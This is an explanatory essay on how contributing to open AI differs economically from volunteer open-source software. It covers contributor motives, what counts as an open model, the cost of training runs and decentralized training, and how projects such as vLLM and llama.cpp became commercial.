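# Contributing to open AI: how its economics differ from volunteer open-source software, and how commercial returns change participation

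## Why do people write open-source software without pay, and what can they contribute to open AI?

Open AI (unrelated to the company OpenAI) means AI models, data, code and tools that their makers release for others to reuse. Its licences, its vocabulary and many of its practices come from open-source software. A program is open source if its licence lets anyone use, study, change and redistribute its source code, the text that programmers write. The Perl programming language (1987), the Linux operating system (1991) and the Apache web server (1994) all grew largely through unpaid work.

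People contribute to open AI in similar ways. They write code, label data, vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and adapt published models to new languages. But training a large model takes more money than volunteers can usually raise, and investors value some companies that use unpaid contributions at billions of dollars. Whether people will keep contributing under those conditions depends a good deal on why they contributed to open-source software.

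### How a patch gets in, and who may use it

A contribution usually starts with a fault or a missing feature. The volunteer copies the code, changes it on her own computer and submits the change as a proposal called a pull request. The project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the program, can read the proposal line by line, and automatic tests check that the change has not broken anything else. A maintainer then asks for corrections, declines the change or merges it into the official version. Once it is merged, everyone who installs the next release gets it. If the maintainers decline it, the licence still allows her to publish her own version, called a fork.

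Before websites such as GitHub made it routine to propose changes, developers sent patches (small files of changes) to mailing lists. Apache began when seven users of an older web server grew tired of waiting for its owners to adopt their fixes. Anyone could suggest a change to Apache, but only a much smaller group could make one. Significant changes needed at least three yes votes from that group and no vetoes, according to *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2002). In Linux, by contrast, the founder, Linus Torvalds, made the final decision.

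The licence determines what a company may do with open-source code. Under a permissive licence, such as MIT, BSD or Apache 2.0, the company can build the code into a product, alter it, sell it and keep its alterations secret. The GNU General Public License, which Richard Stallman's Free Software Foundation introduced in the 1980s, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release its source code on the same terms. Neither kind of licence requires the company to pay the people who wrote the code.

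### The price of an evening

Lerner and Tirole, both economists, found this behaviour startling and set out to explain it with ordinary tools. They gave little weight to altruism. Many of the beneficiaries were Fortune 500 companies, and nobody had explained why programmers should be more generous than people in other industries. On their account a programmer takes part only if she comes out ahead on this sum:

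*net benefit = (immediate benefit − immediate cost) + (delayed benefit − delayed cost)*

A volunteer programmer mainly gives up time, which she could have spent earning money elsewhere, working for her employer or writing her thesis. Two immediate benefits can offset this. Fixing a bug may help her do her own job, and an interesting project may be more fun than the task her boss has set. The delayed benefits are job offers, access to investors and the esteem of other programmers. Lerner and Tirole grouped these as a "signalling incentive", which grows stronger the more visible the work is to the people who matter, the more effort affects the result, and the more the result reveals about talent. Open code does well on all three. Outsiders can see who wrote which part and judge whether the problem was hard, which they can't do with a closed commercial program.

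Suppose a system administrator's web server fails whenever a visitor sends one rare kind of request, and restarting it takes her half an hour a month. One evening she spends three hours finding and fixing the fault. If she values her time at $50 an hour, the fix costs her $150 and saves her $300 over the next year, so it would be worth making even if nobody else used the program. Sending the fix to the project takes another hour, worth $50, because she has to write a test and an explanation and reply to the maintainer. But if she kept the fix to herself, she would have to add it again to every new release, which might take a quarter of an hour four times a year and so also cost $50. On these invented figures, sharing costs her nothing extra, so a little pleasure in the work, or her name in a public record that an employer may one day read, is enough reason to share. Thousands of companies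 can then run the corrected server without paying her, and her own copy still works just as well.

The example depends on the job fitting into an evening. In *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, the legal scholar Benkler (2002) argued that a project can run on unpaid effort if it is modular, meaning that people can make its parts separately and at different times; if most of the parts are small; and if combining them, including weeding out bad or malicious ones, takes little effort. The total size of the job matters much less. Fifteen thousand hours of work is about three months' full-time labour for each of thirty people, or half an hour for each of thirty thousand, and people need hardly any incentive to give half an hour. Volunteers mapped the craters of Mars in five-minute sittings, for example. A novel is harder to produce this way because chapters written separately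 by strangers do not form a coherent book.

Benkler also argued that volunteer production depends on contributors having the equipment they need. For a century and a half, producing information took presses, studios and transmitters, which made it a business for those with capital. Cheap personal computers ended that and left human creativity as the main scarce input. A contributor can write a patch for Apache on a computer she already owns, but training a large model takes equipment that individual volunteers generally don't have.

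Lerner and Tirole worked from four cases, all of them successes. Omidmand and Nosratabadi (2026), in *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software*, pooled 41 later studies, with a main analysis of 9,632 people in open-source projects and related settings such as citizen science. They measured how closely each motive correlated with effort, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Identification with the community scored 0.28, reputation 0.26, pay 0.25, enjoyment 0.24 and altruism 0.21. These correlations are modest and similar, and no single motive accounts for even a tenth of the differences in effort.

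The result for reputation fits the theory best. Reputation motives correlated with effort at 0.35 on platforms that display points, ranks or badges, and at zero on platforms that don't, although only three samples came from the latter. Early accounts disagreed about how visible contributors were. Lerner and Tirole wrote that Apache credited every contributor on its website, while Benkler wrote in the same year that it published no individual names. Career motives correlated with effort at 0.11, which is weaker than the economists' emphasis on job offers would suggest, though that figure rests on four small samples.

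Needing the software oneself was not reliably related to effort. Omidmand and Nosratabadi attribute this to such people often stopping once their problem is solved, as the administrator with the faulty server might. Older data seem consistent with this explanation. Lerner and Tirole reported that, of nearly 13,000 contributors to 3,149 projects, more than three-quarters had contributed only once, and the top tenth had written 72% of the code.

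### How many of them are really unpaid?

In a 2024 survey, 60% of open-source maintainers called themselves unpaid hobbyists, the same share as the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security*. Of all respondents, 44% were unpaid and would have liked some money, while 16% were unpaid and content. For 24%, maintenance was an explicit part of a salaried job, and 25% received some money from donation programmes. In the previous year's survey, 13% said they earned most or all of their income from maintaining projects and 23% said they earned some of it, according to Tidelift's *Despite increasing demands, most maintainers still don't get paid for their work*. Tidelift's business was arranging payment for maintainers, so it had an interest in showing that they wanted to be paid.

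GitHub, the Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers estimate that organisations put about $7.7 billion a year into open-source software, according to ITPro's *The open source industry is booming as firms invest billions in ecosystem*. About 86% of that is the working time of their own employees and contractors. These figures give a different impression from counts of contributors, but the two are compatible because a headcount treats a company engineer who works on Linux all week the same as a hobbyist who maintains a small library on Sundays.

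Firms pay people to work on open-source software because they expect to gain from it. The Linux Foundation, which has corporate members and therefore an interest in a favorable result, estimated that the hundred largest contributors gained $23.2 billion in benefits between 2018 and 2025 on an investment of $3.9 billion. Lerner and Tirole had already observed in 2002 that many of Apache's newer contributors worked on it as part of their jobs. Employers pay for these contributors' time, which is the main thing they would otherwise give up. Open-source software was therefore never purely a gift economy, and it would be a mistake to judge open AI against one.

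### What counts as open in AI

Anyone who has a program's source code can rebuild the program. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are enough to run it, but rebuilding it or finding out why it behaves as it does also requires the training code and training data. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if its developer withholds the code and data. A fully open model includes those as well.

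The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has one for AI. According to Linåker, Osborne and colleagues in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), it requires the weights, the code, and either the training data or sufficiently detailed information about it. Few releases meet this definition; Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found none with the required data recipe. Mozilla's example of a complete release is a Swiss national model, which a public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with weights, data and training code.

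Licences also impose restrictions. Meta lets others adapt its Llama models, but they must keep the Llama name in any model they derive from them, and users above a certain size need a special licence. A developer at the Chinese company Ant Group told Linåker and colleagues that he could not even apply for access because he was identified as being in mainland China.

The missing data is the more serious problem for a contributor. With weights alone, she can test a model, compress it or fine-tune it (train it a little further for a language or task), but she cannot inspect its training text and send in a correction. For example, two outside researchers found that certain rare fragments of text make language models fail in a repeatable way, apparently because the fragments appeared too seldom in the training text. That explanation is much easier to check when the training text is public. Ai2,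 a non-profit institute that publishes its data, used the finding to improve its own models.

### Six places to contribute

Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects that make open large language models, the kind of AI that generates text. They began with the 250 most downloaded candidates on Hugging Face, a company whose website is the main place for publishing models. That list included no community-run projects, so the researchers added several they knew of. The sample therefore shows the range of practices but not how common each one is. One of the four researchers works for Hugging Face, whose SmolLM is among the 14 projects. The study is still a rare close look at who contributes what. The researchers divide contributions into six domains: software, evaluation, data, community work, models and compute.

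Open AI most resembles Apache in its software. Developers train and run models with ordinary open-source programs, and they fix these programs as they would any other open-source software. Ai2's team, for example, found and reported an error in how PyTorch, a widely used AI library, shuffled numbers. The National Library of Norway worked with Hugging Face to translate code into a framework the National Library needed, and both benefited. Such contributions are limited by skill. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that grew out of an online community, said that outsiders seldom contribute to its training library because so few know enough to do so.

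Evaluating models takes a broader range of knowledge. EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness runs different models through the same tests so that anyone can compare them, and researchers can add their own tests. Speakers of languages that AI companies have neglected can write questions that the companies' engineers could not. This work is modular in Benkler's sense, because people can add a new test without changing the old ones.

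Volunteers can contribute data in small pieces. More than 3,000 people contributed to Aya, which aimed to cover 101 languages and was led by the non-profit arm of the start-up Cohere. Members of SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation, gave over 60,000 responses to surveys on toxic language. But Linåker and colleagues class data as tightly coupled to the rest of the project, because somebody must clear the copyright, set common standards, filter the results and fit them to the training run. Integrating an answer takes more effort than giving one, so a core team ends up with much of the control.

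Community work covers documentation, recruiting, teaching and answering questions. Masakhane, a grassroots network for African languages, taught newcomers programming, experimental design and academic writing, and several went on to graduate study abroad. Lerner and Tirole expected few people to volunteer for this kind of work, because they can show little of their talent to other programmers by doing it. Masakhane decided to hire a community manager because volunteers kept leaving when their jobs or lives changed.

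Working on a model is unlike contributing a patch to a program. Few outsiders take part in pre-training, the first and most expensive stage. SpeakLeash has about a hundred active members on its chat server, but a small internal team does most of the training, and its representative doubted that Poland had many more experts at that level. Outsiders instead adapt models after release. The Indonesian company GoTo turned SEA-LION, a model from the research programme AI Singapore, into a customer-service assistant that works in Javanese and Sundanese. Volunteers built a model called Maya from the Aya models. Such work is useful, but it is seldom incorporated into the original model. While a maintainer can merge a bug fix into a program's next release, a fine-tuned model usually remains separate from the original, and its maker may never speak to the original's developers.

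The computing power for training models comes almost entirely from institutions, and individuals can contribute little of it. The BigScience workshop, which had about a thousand volunteers, trained its BLOOM model on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay, and SpeakLeash trained its models at Poland's Cyfronet centre. Cloud companies also offer research credits.

A model project starts closed and opens up at the end, whereas a software project tends to work in much the same way throughout, so volunteers on a model project mostly arrive after the big decisions have been made. They may also find a smaller audience than Apache's contributors had. Earlier research cited by Linåker and colleagues found that 1% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99% of downloads, and that users flock to a new model and soon move on to the next. If contributors want lasting recognition from their peers,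 as Lerner and Tirole supposed, they may find it hard to get by working on models.

### What the developers say they want

Linåker and colleagues sort the interviewees' reasons into social, economic and technological ones. Many would have been familiar in 2002, including recognition, careers, learning, a passion for the work and shared tools that everyone needs. A developer at SCB 10X, the technology arm of a Thai bank, applied the signalling argument to companies, saying that if a company keeps its model private, "no one will know how good your model is."

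Other reasons are more specific to AI. The social motives include widening access to the technology, teaching newcomers, and getting neglected languages into models. Masakhane's representative recalled that others had collected African-language datasets which African researchers then had to pay for, so the network made its own. Staff at public institutions felt that work funded by taxpayers should go back to the public. The economic motives include saving money by building on an existing model, entering new markets, and pooling effort to compete with much larger American and Chinese companies. Developers also had technological motives. They wanted to reproduce closed systems in the open, agree on common standards, and prove that small models can compete with big ones.

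These are mainly the motives of people who run projects, often as paid staff. The study's evidence about volunteers comes largely from organisers, who said that volunteers joined BigScience to learn from one another, or Aya because they had seen their own languages left out. The organisers may well be right, but these motives are a weak basis for predicting how much work volunteers will do. In Omidmand and Nosratabadi's pooled data, altruism correlated at 0.53 with people's stated intention to go on contributing, but at only 0.21 with their actual effort. Pay correlated at 0.25 with both, although the figure for intention is based on just three samples. The most likely reason is that employers set aside time for their staff to contribute, while volunteers have to find it after work.

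## Why does it cost more to contribute to a model than to a program?

Fixing the faulty web server in the earlier example took a programmer four hours on a computer she already owned. Nobody can pre-train a large model that way. During pre-training, a model learns from an enormous body of text, and the main expense is time on specialised chips. Somebody has to pay for weeks or months of that time before there is a good model.

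### The price of a training run

Engineers estimate how much computing a run needs with a short formula:

*training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the words and fragments of words in its training text. For each token, the computer runs the model forwards to predict the next token, which takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards to find how each weight should change, which takes about four more operations per weight.

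By the formula, training a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on 4 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.7×10²³ operations. Nvidia's A100, a chip (or GPU) from 2020, can sustain perhaps 1.25×10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 40% of its theoretical maximum. At that speed, the training run takes about 370,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip). Rents vary with the chip and the contract, but at an assumed $2 an hour the bill would be about $750,000, compared with $200 of one person's time for the web-server fix.

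Real training runs often take more GPU time than the calculation above predicts. *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (Ali, Fromm and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of about the same size that a German consortium built for the 24 official languages of the European Union. Training it on 6 trillion tokens took about 812,000 A100 GPU-hours. The calculation predicts 560,000, so each hour delivered only about 70% of the computing assumed. The formula predicts the number of operations well. For the Swiss national model, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, it gives 6.3×10²⁴ operations, close to the developers' own estimate of 6.74×10²⁴ in *Apertus* (2025). That run used about 6 million GPU-hours on newer chips.

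The formula covers one successful run and leaves out any work a team has to repeat. *Pythia* (2023) reports that training a set of eight small models once took 136,070 A100-hours in total. The team also trained a second set on text without duplicates, then had to retrain both sets, which brought the total to 544,280 hours.

The largest commercial models of 2025, such as xAI's Grok 4, used about a thousand times as much computing as the largest training runs on computers pooled over the internet, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* (2025). Those pooled runs took between 6×10²² and 6×10²³ operations. On chips as fast as the Swiss ones, at the same $2 an hour, the computing for a run a thousand times larger would cost roughly $100 million to $1 billion. Epoch AI estimated that the computing used for frontier training had recently grown about fivefold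 a year, so the figure for 2026 is probably higher.

### One long job

Cost alone would not rule volunteers out, since Linux has taken far more than $750,000 worth of labour. Benkler argued that the total hardly matters if people can do the work in small, separate pieces, but pre-training doesn't divide that way.

In each training step, every chip processes part of the next batch of text and works out how the weights should change. The chips then pool their results and update the weights before starting the next step. A single A100 would need about 42 years for the 7-billion-parameter run. The Teuken team used up to 512 at once. Running together, 512 chips could finish in a month, but only because fast cables on one site let them exchange results constantly. If one chip fails, the others have to wait. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, roughly one every three hours, when it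 trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) in *Agora*.

The money is also needed early. A small program can be useful to its author in its first week, and each later patch makes it a little better. A half-finished training run also produces a model, but it is usually worse than the models others already give away, so few people have a reason to use or improve it.

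Few organisations can manage such a training run. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, Biderman told a US Senate forum in 2023 that no American academic institution had ever trained a language model with 20 billion parameters or more, while five in France, China and the United Arab Emirates had. Biderman, who directs EleutherAI, was asking for public money, and she attributed the difference to governments that had given their universities computing power. American universities had plenty of researchers who could have learned to train such models.

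Marin, which began at Stanford in 2025, comes closest to running pre-training the way people run open-source software. Its developers publish code, data recipes and failed experiments as they go, and discuss changes on GitHub. In August 2026 they started training a model with 535 billion parameters. It uses only 23 billion of them for any one token, which is the number that goes into the formula. They planned to train it on about 18 trillion tokens over roughly three months, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026). The run takes about 2.7×10²⁴ operations on 11 Nvidia systems of 72 GPUs each, according to Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026). The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife donated the computing, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Open Athena, which hosts the project, employs ten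 people to work on it, up from one a year earlier.

Outsiders can influence Marin more than most models, partly because its developers test ideas on a small scale first. Before the main run, they trained four models of 1.6 billion to 27.7 billion parameters, noticed an irregularity that might have ruined the main run, and changed the recipe. Hall reports that an earlier set of small models let the team predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2%. A volunteer with a good idea can therefore get evidence for it without a three-month run. But even the four test models used about 1% as much computing as the main run, and that 1% would cost about $120,000 at the A100 prices above.

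Nobody can correct a trained model line by line. A program that prints dates in the wrong order has a fault in a few lines that a maintainer can read, but when a model gets Polish verb endings wrong, the cause lies somewhere among billions of numbers that mean little individually. A volunteer can train the model further on good Polish, but this changes a great many numbers at once. The maintainer can't review the change by reading the new weights. She can only test the new model, and her tests may not reveal that it has become worse at something else. If a second volunteer has meanwhile improved the model's arithmetic, he has probably changed many of the same numbers, so she can't simply accept both changes.

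### What is still cheap

Much of the other work still fits Benkler's conditions. An inference engine, the software that runs a trained model efficiently, is an ordinary program. Someone who makes it faster can send a pull request, and the improvement remains useful when people switch to another model. People can also contribute tests and training examples in small pieces, although a correction to the pre-training text has no effect until somebody pays for another training run.

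Fine-tuning a model takes more than an evening of someone's time, but it costs far less than pre-training. To turn an early version of Teuken into a model that follows instructions, Ali and colleagues used eight H100 GPUs for two and a half days. That is 480 GPU-hours, or less than $1,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. University departments and some hobbyists can afford this, but they may then struggle to pay to run the model. In a survey of 1,411 developers conducted for Mozilla, 27% named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, more than named any other challenge.

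These costs explain why most collaboration on models comes after release. Before release, a bad change to the single training run can waste the whole budget, so a small team has good reason to keep control. After release, a thousand people can each download the weights and try something different without permission, and a failed experiment costs nobody else anything. Linåker and colleagues name only a few projects that opened up earlier, among them Marin, EleutherAI and BigScience.

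### Users who move on

Releasing a model does not mean that anybody will work on it. In *The AI Community Building the Future*, Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024) found that 1% of the 348,181 models they examined on Hugging Face accounted for 99% of downloads, and more than 70% had no downloads at all. The site had grown to 1.88 million models by 2025, and 2,875 of them, about 0.15%, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). The two studies use different cut-offs, so they don't show whether downloads have become more or less concentrated.

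Osborne and colleagues point out that open-source software activity on GitHub is also concentrated in a few popular projects. The bigger difference is in the communities around those projects. Earlier research that Linåker and colleagues review calls developers on Hugging Face "nomadic" because they move on to newer models. Software communities tend to form around one stable project and stay for years. The people who gather around a model are mostly users, and they ask for documentation, help or wider access more often than they offer improvements. Most model maintenance aims to raise performance, while software maintainers spend more of their time fixing bugs and adding features.

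A fix to Apache goes into the next release and all later ones. Model weights are hard to repair, and someone who spends a month improving a model may find that a company has released a better one, trained with ten times the computing power, and that nobody is interested in hers anymore. She can reuse her data and tests on the new model, but she has to repeat the training. It therefore makes more sense for her to maintain a dataset or a test suite than a model.

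### Adapters and merging

Some developers hope better technique will remove these obstacles. Adapters already make fine-tuning cheaper by leaving the original weights unchanged and adding a small number of new ones. Suppose one layer of a model contains a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, almost 17 million numbers. In the most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a volunteer instead trains two thin grids, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096. The computer multiplies them and adds the product to the original grid. The volunteer trains only about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the total, and needs much less memory, so one good graphics card is often enough for a small model.

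The result is a small file that anyone with the same model can attach or remove, so it is the closest equivalent to a software patch. But people can't read it, and it fits only the model she trained it for.

Merging combines models after people have fine-tuned them separately. In its simplest form, a developer takes each volunteer's changes to the original weights and adds some fraction of them together:

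*merged = original + a × (model A − original) + b × (model B − original)*

Merging volunteers' changes needs no further training, and an ordinary computer can do it for a small model. But the changes can cancel out. If a weight starts at 0.50, and one volunteer's training raises it to 0.56 while another's lowers it to 0.46, adding both changes in full gives 0.52. That keeps only a third of the first volunteer's increase and turns the second's decrease into an increase. Whether this harms the model depends on how much that weight matters, which nobody can tell by looking at it. Merging generally works best when the models share an ancestor and have learned skills that don't conflict, but the maintainer still has to test the result.

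Adapters and merging both start from a model that somebody has already paid to pre-train. They let more people build on that model, but they don't reduce the cost of pre-training the next one.

### Training over the internet

Training on scattered machines is a more direct answer, because it would let people share the cost of pre-training itself. In 2021, volunteers on consumer hardware took 22 days to finish a run that would have taken a standard eight-GPU server more than three months, according to *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026). Larger models are much harder to train this way because of the data the machines must exchange. Epoch AI calculated that training a model the size of DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter V3 by the ordinary method would take 5,000 years over a typical home connection, which uploads about 60 megabits a second.

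One solution is to merge repeatedly during training. Each participant trains a full copy of the model for a while, and then everyone exchanges a compressed record of how their weights have changed, averages the changes and continues from the result. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the largest such run completed by late 2026, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, compressed more than 146-fold. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in the usual way on nearly twice as much text. This is a technical success, although Llama 2 dates from 2023.

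Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which are data-centre chips, could join the Covenant run without asking permission. On average, about 17 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 contributed over the whole run. They earned rewards through a blockchain, so they were not volunteers in the usual sense.

Avraham and colleagues, at the start-up Pluralis Research, tried to admit smaller machines by splitting an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven stages, with each machine holding only one. The machines passed intermediate results between stages at about a hundredth of the normal volume. Machines working on the same stage averaged 5% of their weights at a time in the background, so none had to wait. Between May and June 2026, 330 outside machines helped train the model on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. The system processed 63% as much text as a conventional cluster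 with the same chip capacity would have, even though machines kept joining and leaving.

Requests to join came from 612 internet addresses, but only 208 ever got in, mainly because Pluralis limited the run to 60 outside machines at a time. Few of these machines can have been ordinary home computers, since each needed at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and 80 gigabytes of main memory. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of main memory, which is normal for a server. Over the run, the share of RTX 4090s, an older gaming card, fell from about 32% to 9%, and a data-centre card became the most common. Pluralis also kept 44 machines of its own in the chain, including all those for the first and last stages. The whole run took 3.1×10²² operations, less than a fifth of the computing in the 7-billion-parameter example. At the same A100 prices, a company could have rented enough computing for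 the run for about $140,000.

| Training run | Approximate operations | Where the computing came from |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 3.1×10²² | Outside contributors and the company's own machines |
| The 7-billion-parameter example | 1.7×10²³ | Rented chips, about $750,000 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8×10²³ | About 17 participants at a time, with eight or more GPUs each |
| Marin 535B | 2.7×10²⁴ | A foundation's gift |
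| Apertus 70B | 6.7×10²⁴ | A Swiss public supercomputer |
| Grok 4 | 6×10²⁵ to 6×10²⁶ | A company's data centre |

The gap between internet and frontier training could narrow. Epoch AI found that the largest internet training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, four times as fast as frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts the trends will continue, because someone would have to gather the chips. Spreading the work across many places also makes training less efficient. In one set of experiments with the averaging method, going from one group of machines to eight lowered quality as much as cutting the computing by a third. If that trend held up to 10,000 groups, a run would need about six times as much computing as one in a data centre to get the same result.

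An open model can be useful without matching the frontier, however, and volunteers have assembled large amounts of computing power before. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on donated machines, reached 2.4×10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. At that rate, it would perform about 2×10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough in principle to train the Swiss model three times. But Folding@home could share its work among volunteers more easily, because it could send each computer a separate piece of simulation and wait for the answer, and volunteers didn't need a server with 80 gigabytes of memory.

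## Who is paid when an open-source AI project becomes a company?

People can still improve an inference engine by sending in patches, much as they did with Apache. Three of the best-known engines, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, began in 2023 as the work of one person or a small group who gave the code away. By the end of 2026, thousands of other people had contributed to the code. Investors had valued companies founded by the maintainers of vLLM and SGLang at $800 million and $400 million respectively, and the core team of llama.cpp had taken jobs at Hugging Face.

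### vLLM becomes Inferact

The Sky Computing Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, built vLLM to let one set of chips answer many people at once. While a model writes an answer, it stores intermediate results for every token so far, which takes a lot of memory. An engine that reserves one continuous block of memory for each answer has to estimate the answer's length in advance. If it reserves room for 2,000 tokens and the answer takes 200, it wastes 90% of the space. According to SiliconANGLE's *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM* (2026), vLLM's best-known feature, PagedAttention, greatly reduces this waste because it can store the results in separate places in memory.

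Companies were involved in vLLM early. Bornstein, Cui and Raghuram (2026) recall in *Investing in Inferact* that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hosted the first vLLM meetup and gave the team a grant. By July 2024 the groups maintaining vLLM included Berkeley, Amazon's cloud division, IBM, Databricks and the start-up Neural Magic, according to vLLM (2024). The project was joining a foundation at the time so that "no one party will have exclusive control" over its future. It later moved to the PyTorch Foundation, which promises neutral governance.

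In January 2026 four vLLM maintainers, Simon Mo, Woosuk Kwon, Kaichao You and Roger Wang, launched a company called Inferact with $150 million from investors. The founding team also included Ion Stoica, who directs the Berkeley lab and co-founded Databricks. Bornstein and colleagues, whose firm co-led the investment, reported that vLLM had more than 2,000 contributors, including over 50 core developers.

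Contributions to vLLM continued after the launch. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) reports that the project accepted 1,918 changes in June 2026, about 64 a day. Two months later, vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* credited 270 contributors, 76 of them new. Many of these newcomers may be doing the work for an employer.

SGLang took a similar route. Ying Sheng and others created it in 2023 at LMSys, a non-profit founded by university researchers. In May 2026 Sheng and Banghua Zhu launched a company, RadixArk, with $100 million from investors including the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. RadixArk sells commercial tools based on SGLang and on Miles, a training program that it also gives away, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD back $100M round for AI tooling startup RadixArk* (2026).

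### llama.cpp joins Hugging Face

Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp so that people could run Meta's LLaMA model on a laptop. Meta's own code required Nvidia hardware. In *9 posts tagged “georgi-gerganov”*, the programmer Willison quotes the original documentation, where Gerganov wrote "This was hacked in an evening" and said he had no idea whether the program worked correctly.

The main trick was to store each weight less precisely. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which is more memory than many laptops have free, but only 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The model loses some accuracy but fits in an ordinary laptop's memory.

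Three months later Gerganov founded a company, ggml.ai, to support the work, with funding from the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, found that the company had no clear business model. Friedman and Gross invested through a SAFE, an agreement that turns an investor's money into shares when the company next raises funds. Their agreement set no maximum price and gave no discount, so they would have paid as much per share as investors who came in later and took less risk. The terms were generous to Gerganov, but the money could not pay for maintenance indefinitely.

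In February 2026, Gerganov and the core team became full-time employees of Hugging Face. The code kept its permissive MIT licence. Lee and colleagues compare the deal to an "acqui-hire", a purchase made mainly to employ a team, and report no price. In September, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, as Huang announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). The team could therefore end up working for Nvidia, whose hardware llama.cpp had made optional. The project reached version 1.0.0 in November, according to ggml-org's *llama.cpp v1.0.0* (2026).

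Lee and colleagues also used email addresses and GitHub profiles to match contributors to employers for all 7,681 pull requests that llama.cpp had accepted up to March 2026. Individuals wrote about 65% of the accepted changes in the earliest quarters but only about 30% by 2026, as the core team and company employees took a growing share. The project also grew, so individuals did not necessarily contribute less work in total.

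Chipmakers had a direct reason to contribute, since a device that can't run popular models is harder to sell. Across the types of hardware that llama.cpp supports, the median number of accepted changes was 40. Companies that release models did far less. Across the 69 model families with at least five accepted changes, the median owner had contributed none of them. The core team and people with no known employer did most of the work on these model families, and the model companies gained users without paying for that work.

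Nvidia benefited in the same way. The part of llama.cpp written for its chips had about 800 accepted changes, the most for any vendor, but Nvidia's engineers wrote only a minority of them. The largest single contributor was a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology acting as an individual.

### What investors buy when the code is free

Inferact doesn't own vLLM and can't charge for copies of it, but the GPUs that run it are expensive. According to Bornstein and colleagues, more than 400,000 GPUs are running vLLM at any moment. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, they would cost about $7 billion a year, so an improvement to vLLM that let users do the same work with 1% fewer GPUs would save about $70 million a year.

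Inferact gets none of that saving automatically, because anyone can install the faster version. It has to sell something that customers can't download. As a hypothetical example, take a bank that spends $20 million a year on chips to run its models. The bank can use vLLM for free, but it needs engineers who understand the engine, and there are few of them. If Inferact ran the system and cut the chip bill by 10%, the bank would save $2 million a year and could pay Inferact $1 million of it. Inferact seems to be planning a service of this kind. SiliconANGLE inferred from the company's announcement and a job advertisement that it would sell a managed version of vLLM, with tools for monitoring it and recovering from failures.

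The maintainers have an advantage in selling such a service because they know the code and other companies already come to them. Mo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inferact Launched* that developers of new models work with the team so that vLLM can run those models from the day of release.

Project leads also influence what gets built. In vLLM, a group of twelve publishes a plan each quarter, and work outside the plan may get less attention from reviewers, according to the project's *Governance Process*. A customer who needs a feature soon might well prefer to hire people who help write that plan. The same document states that "No one buys their way into governance", because the right to approve changes belongs to individuals. But a company can hire people who already have that right, or be founded by them, and its investors then benefit from their influence.

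Free code also limits what Inferact can charge. Red Hat, which sells support for open-source software, launched an AI Inference Server built around vLLM in 2025, according to TBR's *AI Inferencing Takes Center Stage at Red Hat Summit 2025*. According to vLLM's *Introducing Kinference* (2026), another company, Buoyant, released a free tool in November 2026 for managing large vLLM installations, which is close to what Inferact seemed likely to sell.

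### Who received what

| Group | vLLM | llama.cpp |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Shares in Inferact | Investors' money for ggml.ai, then jobs at Hugging Face |
| Other core developers | Mostly salaries, from Inferact, Red Hat, chipmakers and others | Salaries at Hugging Face or elsewhere for many; others contribute as individuals |
| Employers | A free engine that supports their chips, models or services | The same |
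| University | A Berkeley fund invested in Inferact | No university founded the project |
| Occasional contributors | The software, experience and a public record of their work | The same |

The UC Berkeley Chancellor's Fund was among Inferact's investors, so it appears to have bought its stake as the other investors did. If Inferact succeeds, the fund will earn a return on its investment rather than payment for the lab's research. Mo and colleagues did not say how much the fund invested.

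Some people had profited from their knowledge of vLLM before Inferact existed. Neural Magic was the project's top commercial contributor when Red Hat bought the company, according to Enterprise Strategy Group's *Open Source LLMs for Everyone at Scale* (2025). Red Hat gained engineers who already knew the code, and three of the twelve project leads are now those engineers or their colleagues.

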